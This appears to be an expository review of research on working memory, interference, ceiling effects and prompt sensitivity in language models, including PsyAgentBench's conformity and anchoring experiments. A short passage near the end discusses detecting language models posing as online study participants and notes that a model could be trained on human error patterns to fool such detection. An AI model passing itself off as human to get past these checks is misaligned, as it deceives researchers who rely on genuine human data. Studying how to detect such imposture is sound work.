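In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) found that performance declined as n increased in all 15 models tested, which came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Gong, who also led the ChatGPT study, gave the models the correct answers to all earlier letters so that their own errors couldn't build up. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. The models' answers fitted a different n better than the assigned one in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them small models at 4-back or above. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these results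 how the best current models would perform.

Most of the errors were on lures. At 2-back, the typical model accepted 79% of the letters that repeated one or three places back, but only 4% of other non-matches. This pattern is close to what a model would produce if it accepted any letter that had appeared recently. No single value of n describes that rule, so Gong's check could miss a model that was following it.

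The models' internal activity contained the information they needed. A simple classifier using this activity could distinguish 2-back and 3-back matches from lures almost perfectly, although the models' own answers barely distinguished them. When models missed a 2-back match, the attention heads most important for the task were focused away from the relevant item only 16% of the time.

Gong then tried to improve the models in two ways. Sharpening the attention of these heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about the letters at every position except the correct one raised it by 0.60. Gong concludes that the models can find the right letter but that other letters interfere when they use it. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) had already reported signs of interference, including a bias towards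 recent items.

Blurring every letter except the correct one also makes that letter stand out, so part of the improvement may come from showing the model where to look. Still, the result fits interference much better than a lack of storage space.

### What happens as outdated values pile up?

Psychologists use the term proactive interference when older information makes newer information harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for it with a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: seascape". Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, mixed with those of the other categories. At the end, the model had to report the latest value for every category.

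They tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok available by May 2025. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so it dropped about as much from 4 values to 40 as from 40 to 400. Larger models lost less accuracy, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, models gave much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared in the list.

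More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference causes the errors independently of length.

But each category had at least 124 outdated values in both cases, and these barely hurt performance when the model had only two categories to report. Outdated values alone therefore don't seem to be enough to cause failure. The difficulty also depends on how many latest values the model has to find at once.

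### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" into the stream. This changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Many of the wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to them.

The researchers got better results by inserting a fake conversation, made up of a question about the current values, an invented answer, and a message starting a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. The remaining updates were the same, so the model could evidently discount old values when the text made them look like part of a finished task.

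Wang and Sun also checked comprehension by asking models where in the text the answers would be. The models correctly answered that they would be at the end, but their accuracy didn't improve. This makes a simple misunderstanding of the task a less likely explanation than in the n-back experiments.

Wang and Sun cite experiments in which human accuracy levels off as outdated items accumulate, and in which instructions to forget reduce interference. The models' accuracy kept falling, and the instructions barely helped. Only the shape of the decline is comparable, because people can repeat about seven digits and would struggle to report 46 values even without interference.

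### Newer models and the opposite test

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended the test to 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They used the same kind of stream and asked the models for either the latest value of each category or the first. Asking for the first value tests retroactive interference, in which newer information makes older information harder to recall.

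Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Average accuracy for the first value was still 96% with 50 values per category but fell to 25% with 300. Every model did better overall with first values than with latest ones. In people, retroactive interference is usually stronger than proactive interference, although longer practice with the old material can reverse this.

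Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy across all lengths into a score with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus came close to the maximum on both tests. At least for streams of this length, this result is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's suggestion that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. The exact figures warrant some caution because five models from three companies have the same first-value score, 162.5.

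The layout may also explain part of the difference between first and latest values. The stream seems to have opened with one value for each of the 46 categories, so all the first values were together at the top, while the latest values were scattered among other updates. A model could copy the first values from the opening block, but it had to search for each latest value separately. A fairer comparison would also group the latest values at the end.

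Chattaraj and Raj report that larger models were better at recalling first values but not latest ones. This is weak evidence, since the sizes of commercial models are estimates. Chattaraj and Raj list GPT-5 and its cut-down version, GPT-5-nano, at the same 2.5 trillion parameters.

### Storing information and controlling it

People with a larger working memory tend to do better on tests of executive control, which includes ignoring distractions and adapting to new rules. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of models, using the six open models and the 30 prompt versions from their false-memory experiments.

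The models did better than people at remembering items while doing another task. When they had to check sums and remember a number after each one, they scored 92–99%, compared with roughly 53% for people. They had no such advantage at n-back, scoring 67–85% on 3-back, compared with about 75% for people. If a third of the letters were matches, as in the ChatGPT study, a model could get 67% by never reporting a match.

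In tests by De Langis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored 82% on both 2-back and 3-back, noticeably lower than in Hu and Lewis's experiment. The gap could be because De Langis and colleagues averaged over many prompts or because they used a compressed version of the model. This gap is another reason not to treat an n-back score as a fixed capacity.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that models store information well but have trouble manipulating it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* similarly argues that a model could hold its input perfectly and still be limited by interference when rearranging it.

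### Ignoring distractions

In the flanker task, subjects respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the rest. De Langis and colleagues told models to give one response if the middle letter was X or C and another if it was V or B. All the letters in "XXCXX" map to the same response, while the outer letters in "BBCBB" map to the wrong one.

When the outer letters conflicted with the middle one, models were right only 40–60% of the time, about the same as guessing. People score 93–96%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94% without a conflict and 47% with one. A version trained to reason before answering scored 98% and 91%, though it often wrote hundreds of words first.

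This may be a failure to find the middle letter rather than a failure to ignore distractions. A model may have to count to find the middle of a short string, which people can see at a glance, and these strings had up to 11 letters. Some reasoning models' outputs even raised the possibility that "middle" meant the third letter. Miscounting matters little when all the letters call for the same response, so it would produce the same difference between the two conditions as distraction would. Marking the middle letter would show which explanation is right.

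### Adapting to a new rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, subjects match cards by a hidden rule (colour, shape or number) and learn only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. De Langis and colleagues gave the task to their six models and two others that can read images.

When given instructions like those people get, the models scored 12–41%, compared with about 77% for healthy adults. Most scored close to 33%, which is what choosing one of the three rules at random would give. People's errors often come from sticking to the old rule after the rule has changed. The models made few errors of this kind because they hadn't reliably learned the old rule.

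The researchers then advised the models to keep the same rule after a correct answer and switch to another after a wrong one. A program following this advice would make about two errors after each rule change and score roughly 84%. The models scored 20% to 52%, depending on the model and the prompt layout. Reasoning models sometimes did slightly better, but none reached the human level.

The strategy requires remembering only the last card, the last choice and the feedback, so a small working memory can't explain these scores. The models' accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. Their own earlier mistakes may have influenced them, as Gemma's did in the 2-back task.

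A useful control would be to tell the model the current rule and ask it to sort the cards. If it still failed, the problem would be in reading or matching the cards, and the low scores would be weak evidence about its ability to adapt.

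## Why does near-perfect recall hide a bias?

Very high scores can be even harder to interpret than low scores like those on the card-sorting task. Capuano and colleagues suspected that two of their three models had made too few errors to show a clear effect of answering "no". Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. Two conditions may really differ, but their scores are nearly equal because both are close to the maximum.

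### How a ceiling shrinks a difference

Suppose a manipulation lowers people's recall from 90% to 80% and a model's recall from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, the effect on people is ten times as large. But the error rate doubles in both cases, from 10% to 20% for people and from 1% to 2% for the model. The odds of a correct answer also fall by about half in both, from 9:1 to 4:1 for people and from 99:1 to 49:1 for the model.

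Taking the logarithm of the odds turns equal ratios into equal differences. The table also shows the difference in z, the bell-curve conversion used to calculate d′.

| | Recall before | Recall after | Raw difference | Difference in log-odds | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .90 | .80 | .10 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Model | .99 | .98 | .01 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The two effects are close in log-odds, but the human effect is about 1.6 times as large in z. All three comparisons use the same four scores.

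The model's effect is also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, an experimenter needs about 200 independent answers per condition for humans and about 2,300 for the model. With only 20 items per condition, the model would get a perfect score in both conditions in 55% of tests, and the experimenter would see no difference.

### Effects that differ on one scale and match on another

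The statement "models show a weaker bias than people" describes an interaction, meaning that the size of the bias depends on the kind of subject. Such statements can mislead when recall is close to 100%. If a manipulation divided the odds of recall by 2.25 in both people and the model, people might fall from 90% to 80% and the model from 99% to 97.8%. There would be a large interaction in percentages but none in log-odds.

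Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, held that the probability of a correct response matters only for what it reveals about a theoretical quantity, such as memory strength. Researchers therefore have to specify how strength translates into probability before they can interpret an interaction. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates why with two factors whose effects on memory strength add up, but which interact once a curve converts strength into recall. Few researchers would claim to know more about that curve than that recall rises with strength. On this view, they can't meaningfully say that memory strength fell faster after less learning just because recall did.

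Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls such interactions "removable" and lists scales with floors and ceilings among the places where they occur. The problem also arises outside recall, and *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* deals with it in research on why people find repeated statements more believable than new ones.

Some interactions appear on any reasonable scale. If a manipulation lowers recall in people and raises it in models, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can make the two effects equal. A finding that the effects go in opposite directions is therefore safer than a finding that they differ only in size.

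### When every studied item gets a "yes"

Changing the scale doesn't help with a hit rate of exactly 1, which is infinite in log-odds as well as in z. One common fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "old" responses and 1 to the number of items, separately for studied items and foils. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, used it in a comparison of 54 open models with published human data on 13 tasks. For a model that recognises all 20 studied words and wrongly accepts 2 of 20 foils, it works like this:

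corrected hit rate = (20 + 0.5) / (20 + 1) = .976

corrected false-alarm rate = (2 + 0.5) / (20 + 1) = .119

d′ = 1.98 − (−1.18) = 3.16

The fix described by Stanislaw and Todorov changes only the extreme rates, whereas this one treats every subject and condition alike. Neither can restore the information lost at the ceiling. If the model had missed one word, its d′ would be 2.65, which is about 0.5 lower, but going from ten hits to nine would lower d′ by only 0.12. The corrected d′ also depends on test length. A model that recognised all of 200 words and accepted 20 of 200 foils would have the same uncorrected rates but a d′ of 4.08. Small differences in d′ between near-perfect models therefore mean very little.

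### What would count as evidence of no effect?

A non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the experiment couldn't detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing the two as one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. Lakens (*Equivalence Tests*, 2017) searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which relied on a non-significant test. The mistake is especially easy to make when recall is near perfect, because even a real effect will usually fail to reach significance.

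An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher first decides on the smallest effect worth caring about, say 3 percentage points in either direction. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a true effect of −3 or lower, and separately whether they rule out +3 or higher. If the data rule out both, the effect is small enough to ignore. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

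Lakens gives the example of a study that found people judged others more harshly after exposure to organic food. A replication with 184 people found average judgements of 5.22 after organic food and 5.25 in the control group, on a seven-point scale. The difference was far from significant, but that alone wouldn't show there was no effect. The researchers had set equivalence bounds of 0.384 points in either direction, based on the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The tests against both bounds were significant (p = .001 and .004), so the replication could rule out effects of that size or larger.

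Narrow bounds need a lot of data. By Lakens's calculations, an 80% chance of ruling out effects of half a standard deviation or more requires 70 subjects per group, and for a tenth of a standard deviation it requires 1,713 per group. Running a language model is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers, but 1,713 runs with one word list would support a conclusion only about that model and that list.

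An equivalence test can also mislead when recall is near-perfect if its bounds are in percentage points. In the earlier example, a manipulation with the same effect on the odds lowered recall from 90% to 80% in people and from 99% to 97.8% in the model. With bounds of 3 points and enough runs, the model's effect would count as negligible, even though it is as large as the human one in log-odds. Bounds in log-odds avoid this problem. If the model then makes so few errors that the confidence interval is very wide, the test is correctly inconclusive.

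The same reasoning applies to claims that models match people. In the false-memory task used by Hou and colleagues, people accepted critical lures 46 percentage points more often than unrelated new words, while the 54 models did so only 16 points more often. Among the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from new ones, the gap shrank from 29 points to 6 and was no longer significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −11 to 17.5 points. These models may be close to people, and their effect was much larger than GPT-4.1's in the study by Cao and colleagues. But the interval is too wide to show that they are equivalent to people, unless a difference of 17 points counts as negligible.

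### How often do models reach the ceiling?

Wang and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people answered after the material had disappeared from the screen. Each model did each task 50 times, at first with a plain description of the task.

| Task | Maximum | People | GPT-5.4 | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 20 | 6.88 | 20.00 | 20.00 (all nine) |
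| Reverse digit span | 20 | 5.90 | 20.00 | 9.08 (Llama 3 8B) |
| N-back (share correct) | 1 | .866 | .931 | .000 (Qwen3 30B Instruct) |
| Word recognition (correct answers before a third error) | 100 | 34.49 | 100.0 | 42.06 (Llama 3 8B) |
| Tracking where people live after they move | 10 | 6.79 | 8.84 | 4.56 (Qwen3 30B Thinking) |
| Routes on a map | 15 | 10.98 | 15.00 | 12.88 (Llama 3 8B) |
| Crafting recipes | 15 | 12.57 | 15.00 | 10.58 (Llama 3 8B) |
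| Order of events in a story | 10 | 7.96 | 9.80 | 9.22 (Llama 3 8B) |
| Facts from an article | 10 | 7.08 | 10.00 | 9.94 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Retelling a story (similarity to the original) | 1 | .604 | .935 | .683 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

GPT-5.4 had a perfect average on six of the ten tasks. The digit test stopped at 20 digits, so the models' score of 20 is the highest the test allows. When de Langis and colleagues tested strings of up to 50 digits, their six open models still recalled 99–100% of them and showed no upper limit.

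Wang and colleagues describe all the models as near-perfect on all ten tasks, but the table shows six combinations of model and task where the model scored below the average person. Three of these were on n-back, where one model scored zero. Even guessing would get some answers right on a same-or-different task, so the zero looks more like a problem with the format of the model's answers than with its memory.

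Small open models reach near-perfect recall less often. Hou and colleagues tested 54 models, the smallest with 0.36 billion parameters. On average, the models correctly repeated only 61% of three-digit strings in reverse, compared with a near-perfect 96% for people.

In the same study, a ceiling made one human-like result arithmetically impossible for the average model. Subjects study a list of 16 words five times and recall it after each presentation. People recalled 7.2 words the first time and gained about 1.5 words with each repetition. The models started at 13.5 words, so on average they could gain at most 0.6 words per repetition, too few to match the human learning rate. Their recall instead fell by 0.3 words per repetition, which a ceiling doesn't explain. The list stayed visible to the models throughout, and Hou and colleagues decline to treat the models' curve as a measure of learning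 or retention.

### Making the test harder

A longer list may bring a model's recall below the ceiling for some materials, but no practical length is enough for digits. Even where it works, the model and the volunteers no longer take the same test, because nobody can remember a list long enough to cause errors in a good model. So the researcher can match the materials or the difficulty, but usually not both.

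A longer list can also introduce errors that have little to do with the bias. In well-controlled experiments, list length hardly affects human recognition. According to Cao and colleagues, this led some theorists to conclude that recognition errors come mainly from a person's other encounters with the same word, rather than from the other words on the list. If a longer list does push a model below the ceiling, the cause may be a kind of confusion that is weak or absent in people. Position effects may add more errors in a long input.

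Changing the task can make a test harder without making it longer. The six models that could repeat 50 digits forwards correctly reversed between 0% and 83% of 15-digit strings. However, the extra errors reflect difficulty with reversing digits more than with remembering them. Across lengths, the models tested by Hou and colleagues were 42 percentage points less accurate backwards than forwards, while people were only 5 points less accurate. This approach may not keep working either, since eight of the nine models tested by Wang and colleagues could reverse 19 digits or more.

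Making the items more similar lowers scores more reliably, but as in the long fan experiment, it mostly raises false alarms. Similar foils can therefore reveal a bias in what a model wrongly accepts, but not in what it misses. They can also create the effect the experimenter wants to measure. For example, if most foils in a DRM test were related to the list, the model would make more errors, but the critical lure would no longer stand out.

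Adding interference creates a similar problem. When Wang and Sun added outdated values, even large models fell from near-perfect scores, and the errors reflected a failure to pick out the current value. That failure is worth studying in itself, but it can complicate tests of forgetting. Suppose a researcher tests whether models forget denied facts and adds a second story full of competing facts to lower the scores. Any difference in recall might come from how much the competing facts interfere with each original fact. Human experiments often have the same ambiguity, though a volunteer who has waited 20 minutes may also have forgotten the fact altogether.

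### Looking at probabilities instead of answers

A researcher can also keep the easy test and score it more finely, with the log-odds score that Cao and colleagues used in the fan experiment. This is the least intrusive remedy because it leaves the list and the task unchanged.

If a model gives "old" a probability of .9999 for one group of studied words and .99999 for another, the log-odds differ by 2.3, as much as they do between 50% and 91%. Yet the model would answer every question correctly in practice, and nobody using it would notice a bias. Such a difference may show that the conditions affect the model's processing, but it isn't a difference in how much the model forgets.

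A model's answer probabilities can also disagree with the confidence it reports. Hou and colleagues gave models two-choice knowledge questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. They then calculated how often a correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where .5 is chance. On the items used for this comparison, the models' stated confidence scored .569 and their answer probabilities scored .763. The two measures were only weakly correlated within a given model (median .16). People in the original study scored .714 with stated confidence. A fair comparison with people would presumably use the same kind of report from both, but the researcher would then lose the more sensitive measure.

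This analysis could use only the 20 most probable tokens, and in some models the second option was often not among them. This is most likely to happen when a model is very sure of its answer, as it is when recall is near perfect. Free recall is even harder to score this way because a model can express the same fact in many different words.

### Telling a model to forget

Models that remember too well could perhaps be prompted to remember less, and Wang and colleagues tried two prompts for this. In the human prompt, they told the model to simulate a person in a psychology experiment and described the conditions people faced, such as having limited time and seeing the text disappear. In the memory prompt, they added that humans "have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes".

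To compare whole distributions of scores rather than averages, they calculated how far the models' scores would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. They expressed this distance as a share of the scale and subtracted it from 1, so a similarity of 1 means the distributions are identical. With the plain prompt, every model's similarity to people on digit span was only .32.

The human prompt left digit span almost unchanged. The memory prompt, a reminder about limited memory, had a large effect on three of the nine models, all from the Qwen3 family. Two of them dropped to about 13 digits, still almost twice the human average, and the third fell to 4.3, below the human average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 20. On the task about where people live, the memory prompt raised GPT-5.4's score from 8.84 to a perfect 10, which made it less like people. The memory prompt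 made most models clearly more human-like only in story retelling.

The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 the complete responses of five people before it began. Responses from the same task made its scores more human-like than any other prompt did, but responses from a different working-memory task made little difference. The model could learn from five people's digit spans roughly where to start making mistakes with digits, but it apparently didn't infer from them how limited a person's memory for words would be.

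Prompts that ask a model to play a forgetful person are a poor way to look for a memory bias, even when they lower the scores. A model that gets a digit wrong because it is playing this role still has the digit in its context. Any pattern in its errors may reflect what it has learned about how people forget.

### A memory with four slots

A more drastic approach is to take the study text away. In Wang and colleagues' four-slot design, the model answers only from its own notes. This brought scores much closer to the human range on several tasks. On digit span, similarity to people rose by as much as .61, and five of the nine models had spans of 7 to 9 digits.

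Both the size of the store and the prompt contributed to that result. The prompt told models to put only one to three items in each slot when they had to remember an exact sequence, and never to pack a long run into one. Four slots with two digits each hold eight digits, so the prompt more or less imposed the human limit. Llama 3 8B scored 0, but GPT-5.4 managed 19 digits and Claude Opus 4.6 all 20, so those two can't have followed the instructions.

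When the four slots could hold free summaries, the strongest models summarised well enough to lose very little. People answered 7.1 of 10 questions about an article correctly. From their notes alone, Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 10, GPT-5.4 answered 9.5, and Llama 3 8B answered 7.6.

Some of the gains in similarity came from better performance rather than from forgetting. On n-back, the model that scored zero with the plain prompt scored .848 with the store, close to the human .866, and its similarity rose by .83. Llama 3.3 70B went from .315 to .874. Perhaps the instructions or the shorter text helped both models follow the task.

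The store worked better than having the model write a short summary, at least on average across the two models used for the comparison. But both methods shift the loss of information to the note-taking stage, so an experiment on word lists would measure which words the model selects for its notes. If "sleep" appeared in the notes for a list of bed, rest and tired, the model might later identify it as a word from the list. This error could well be a useful analogue of human memory for gist, but it would also depend heavily on the instructions for taking notes.

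Wang and colleagues tested forgetful models on a practical task, predicting what students would remember. They wrote four versions of each of ten short biographies, for example with repeated facts or irrelevant details, and 100 people each read one version and answered ten questions. Plain frontier models predicted that students would get everything right. Identical perfect scores can't show which of two texts is harder, so this is the ceiling problem again. Llama 3 8B with the four-slot store picked the text that people remembered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models improved less consistently. The human results were noisy because each of the 40 texts had only two or three readers, so even an excellent simulator might not have scored much higher.

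### Matching the score without matching the mistakes

A model can reach a human score by making mistakes that people rarely make. After the memory prompt, models often reproduced a whole string of digits with one or two wrong ones in the middle. With the store, they tended to stop early, giving the first five digits of an eight-digit string and nothing more. Wang and colleagues looked at how often one wrong digit followed another:

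| Subjects | Chance of an error after an error |
|---|---|
| People | 71.2% |
| Models told that human memory is limited | 56.1% |
| Models with the four-slot store | 94.1% |

People make errors in runs but often recover before the end of the sequence. The prompted models made more isolated errors, as if they had changed a digit here and there to imitate human error. The models with the store rarely recovered, which is consistent with running out of slots and losing every digit after that. Both methods still raised the similarity score for digit span in some models, because that score counts only how many digits a subject can recall perfectly.

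This difference may be large enough to detect language models posing as people. Researchers who recruit volunteers online need to know that the answers come from people, and language models can now pass many of the older checks. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, instead used a task that language models do too well. They gave online participants and language models a standard serial recall test, which involves reproducing a list in order, and analysed the responses with cognitive models. This method could tell the two groups apart even when the language models had instructions to imitate the limits of human working memory.

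That result applies to models that are given instructions. The experiment with five people's responses suggests that real examples from the same task make a model look more human than instructions do, and someone who wanted to fool such a test could train a model on thousands of them. Passing the test would still show only that the model can copy the human pattern of errors, not that it has the same trouble remembering the list.

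## Which explanations can be ruled out by changing the prompt?

A language model may reproduce a human pattern of errors because its training text describes the experiment and its results. The prompt can also create the pattern, for example by hinting at the answer the experimenter expects. Researchers can test many such explanations by changing one feature of the prompt and checking whether the effect persists.

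| What may be producing the effect | What to vary | Example in a DRM test |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts out a result it knows | Whether the prompt names the experiment | Call the task a false-memory study, or a routine check of a word list |
| The model repeats memorised material | Published or newly written materials | Replace the "sleep" list with a list nobody has published |
| The wording hints at an answer | Several wordings with the same meaning | Rewrite the instructions five ways |
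| The model plays a character | No persona, or several different ones | Compare "You are an elderly volunteer" with no description at all |
| The model prefers an answer for its position or name | The order and labels of the answers | Let A mean "old" in half the runs and "new" in the rest |
| The model declines some questions more than others | How refusals are scored | Report missing answers separately for lures and other words |

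The fullest example of this approach is PsyAgentBench, a set of experiments in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026). It covers social behaviour and decisions, not memory, so its results aren't evidence for or against any memory bias. But its design would transfer to a memory test with few changes, and its results show how much a prompt can matter.

### How PsyAgentBench works

One of the experiments is based on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. In those studies, several people secretly working for the experimenter gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines was as long as a reference line, and then a volunteer answered. Volunteers went along with the group about 37% of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies.

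Bose ran every experiment with two kinds of prompt. The named prompt identified the experiment to the model, for example as a replication of the Asch study, while the blind prompt presented the same task as routine work. Bose also used both a textbook version of the material and one with invented content. For the Asch study, the invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

Bose ran each of the four combinations of these two choices with three personas. One had no description of the model's character, another described it as someone warm and cooperative who "values group harmony highly", and the last described it as someone sceptical who is comfortable disagreeing. Each of the 12 conditions had 20 runs and produced between 120 and 160 usable answers.

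The other four experiments also test well-known effects:

- Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate.
- Framing makes people prefer a sure option when the outcomes are described as gains, and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses.
- The sunk-cost effect makes people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it.
- In minimal-group experiments, people favour their own group even when they belong to it for a trivial reason, such as preferring Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's.

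The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona. The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor has no effect on estimates and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchor does. For framing and sunk cost, the numbers are differences between two proportions.

| | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
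| Conformity | about 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | about 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect | about 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk-cost effect | about 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, minimal groups | – | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

### Five effects with different causes

gpt-oss-120B never followed the group without the label, but with it the model conformed more than twice as often as people do. Its replies gave the correct answer before switching to the consensus, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. A researcher who tested only one kind of prompt, named or blind, would have reported either strong conformity or none. Two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time in all four conditions.

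The absence of conformity under blind prompts may not extend to other set-ups. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) adapted classic visual experiments for models that can read images and found systematic conformity. Bose's models apparently read the line lengths as numbers, which leaves little doubt about the right answer.

Anchoring didn't depend on the label. When the model knew the quantity, the anchor had no effect, and when Bose had invented the quantity, the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that repeating it may have been reasonable, even though it looks like an extreme bias, because the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity. People fall between these two results, since an anchor sways them even when they know something about the answer.

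An older experiment fits this reading. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) wanted an estimation task that GPT-3 couldn't have memorised, so they used the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. Before each string, the prompt contained an unrelated low or high number as an anchor. GPT-3's average estimate was 41.5 after a low number and 41.3 after a high one. This task was also new, but the prompt included the string, which gave the model better evidence than the anchor. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

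A better test would keep the anchor the same and change its stated source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) does this by attributing the anchor to either a random-number generator or a reliable source. A model that uses anchors sensibly should rely on the anchor more when it is attributed to the reliable source.

The framing effect appeared only with the label, and it was larger with invented scenarios than with the textbook one. If the model had been reciting the published percentages, the textbook scenario should have produced the larger effect. However, in the blind tests, which omitted the label, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both descriptions, and this ceiling could have hidden a small framing effect.

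The sunk-cost result has a similar weakness. No combination of label, material and persona changed the model's choices by more than 2 percentage points, and Bose cites a comparison of eight other models that also found little or no effect. But the scenarios state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective. This makes the answer so obvious that earlier spending may have had little chance to affect the choice.

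Bose acknowledges other limits. Only the conformity experiment used more than one model, and each task had just one fixed scenario for its textbook version and one for its invented version. More than a hundred answers to one scenario give a precise figure for that scenario, but they can't show that the difference between versions comes from novelty rather than from some other feature of the two texts. The invented tasks may also have been harder for some models. The Llama models got up to 10% of the symbol-matching questions wrong even without a group to follow, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors.

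### Does a blind prompt keep the experiment secret?

A model trained on text about Asch could treat "this is a replication of the Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform, as well as a description of the task. Bose therefore describes the conformity and framing effects as depending on the label, and does not assume that the model would behave the same way if it recognised the experiment without one. Bose has not yet tested an incorrect label, which would help to separate these possibilities. If a model stopped conforming when told that the Asch task was an anchoring study, it would be following the label rather than the structure of the task.

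A model may recognise the experiment even when the prompt is blind. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, researchers gave five models only the instructions from each of 34 published simulations of social behaviour and asked what the study was about. The models were right 47.6% of the time, and often did better than human judges.

One of these simulations tested whether agents deciding to be friends or enemies would form relationships that were "balanced" under the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory. (For instance, a group of three is balanced if two friends share an enemy.) The original prompts listed who was friends with whom, and some agents mentioned Heider's theory when explaining their choices. In a redesigned version, the agents had different personalities and had to work out the relationships from conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. The harder task may explain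 part of this drop, because an agent that misjudges who its enemies are can't balance its relationships even if it tries to. But adding conversation alone made almost no difference, which supports the researchers' view that recognising the theory mattered.

Recognising a study doesn't always make a model more human-like. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments, mostly on commonsense reasoning. They showed some models the materials of published studies and asked for the papers' titles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 studies, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models that came closer to the right title for a study did not match its human results significantly better.

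This is encouraging, but it can't rule out a modest influence of recognition. The correlation between recognition and human-likeness was slightly positive in all three models tested (about 0.1), and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the data are compatible with values from roughly −0.05 to 0.26. Knowing a paper's title is also a strict standard, because a model could recognise a false-memory test without being able to name any paper about it. And a list like bed, rest, awake and dream is much more famous than most of the materials Wu and colleagues used.

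A memory researcher could run the same check by showing the model the full prompt in a separate conversation and asking what the experiment is for. If the model can't identify the purpose, it is unlikely to have imitated a known result. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because a model that can identify the purpose when asked may not have done so during the test.

### Replacing the published materials

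The invented versions in PsyAgentBench are meant to show how much of an effect remains when the model can't rely on memorised text. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B, which conformed only when given both the label and the agreeable persona. With both, it followed the group in 46.2% of answers on the textbook task but only 3.8% on the symbol task. Bose takes this as a sign that the model was recalling the Asch experiment specifically.

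With the same label and persona, changing the material reduced conformity in gpt-oss-120B only from 96.7% to 85.8%, and Bose suggests a more general mechanism. The contrast with Llama is less clear than it looks, because without the persona, conformity in gpt-oss-120B fell from 83.3% to 39.2%. The drop with the persona was smaller partly because conformity was already near the ceiling. Both models were sensitive to the change of material, though Llama was more so. Its conformity fell by 3.1 in log-odds, compared with 1.6 for gpt-oss-120B with the persona and 2.0 without it.

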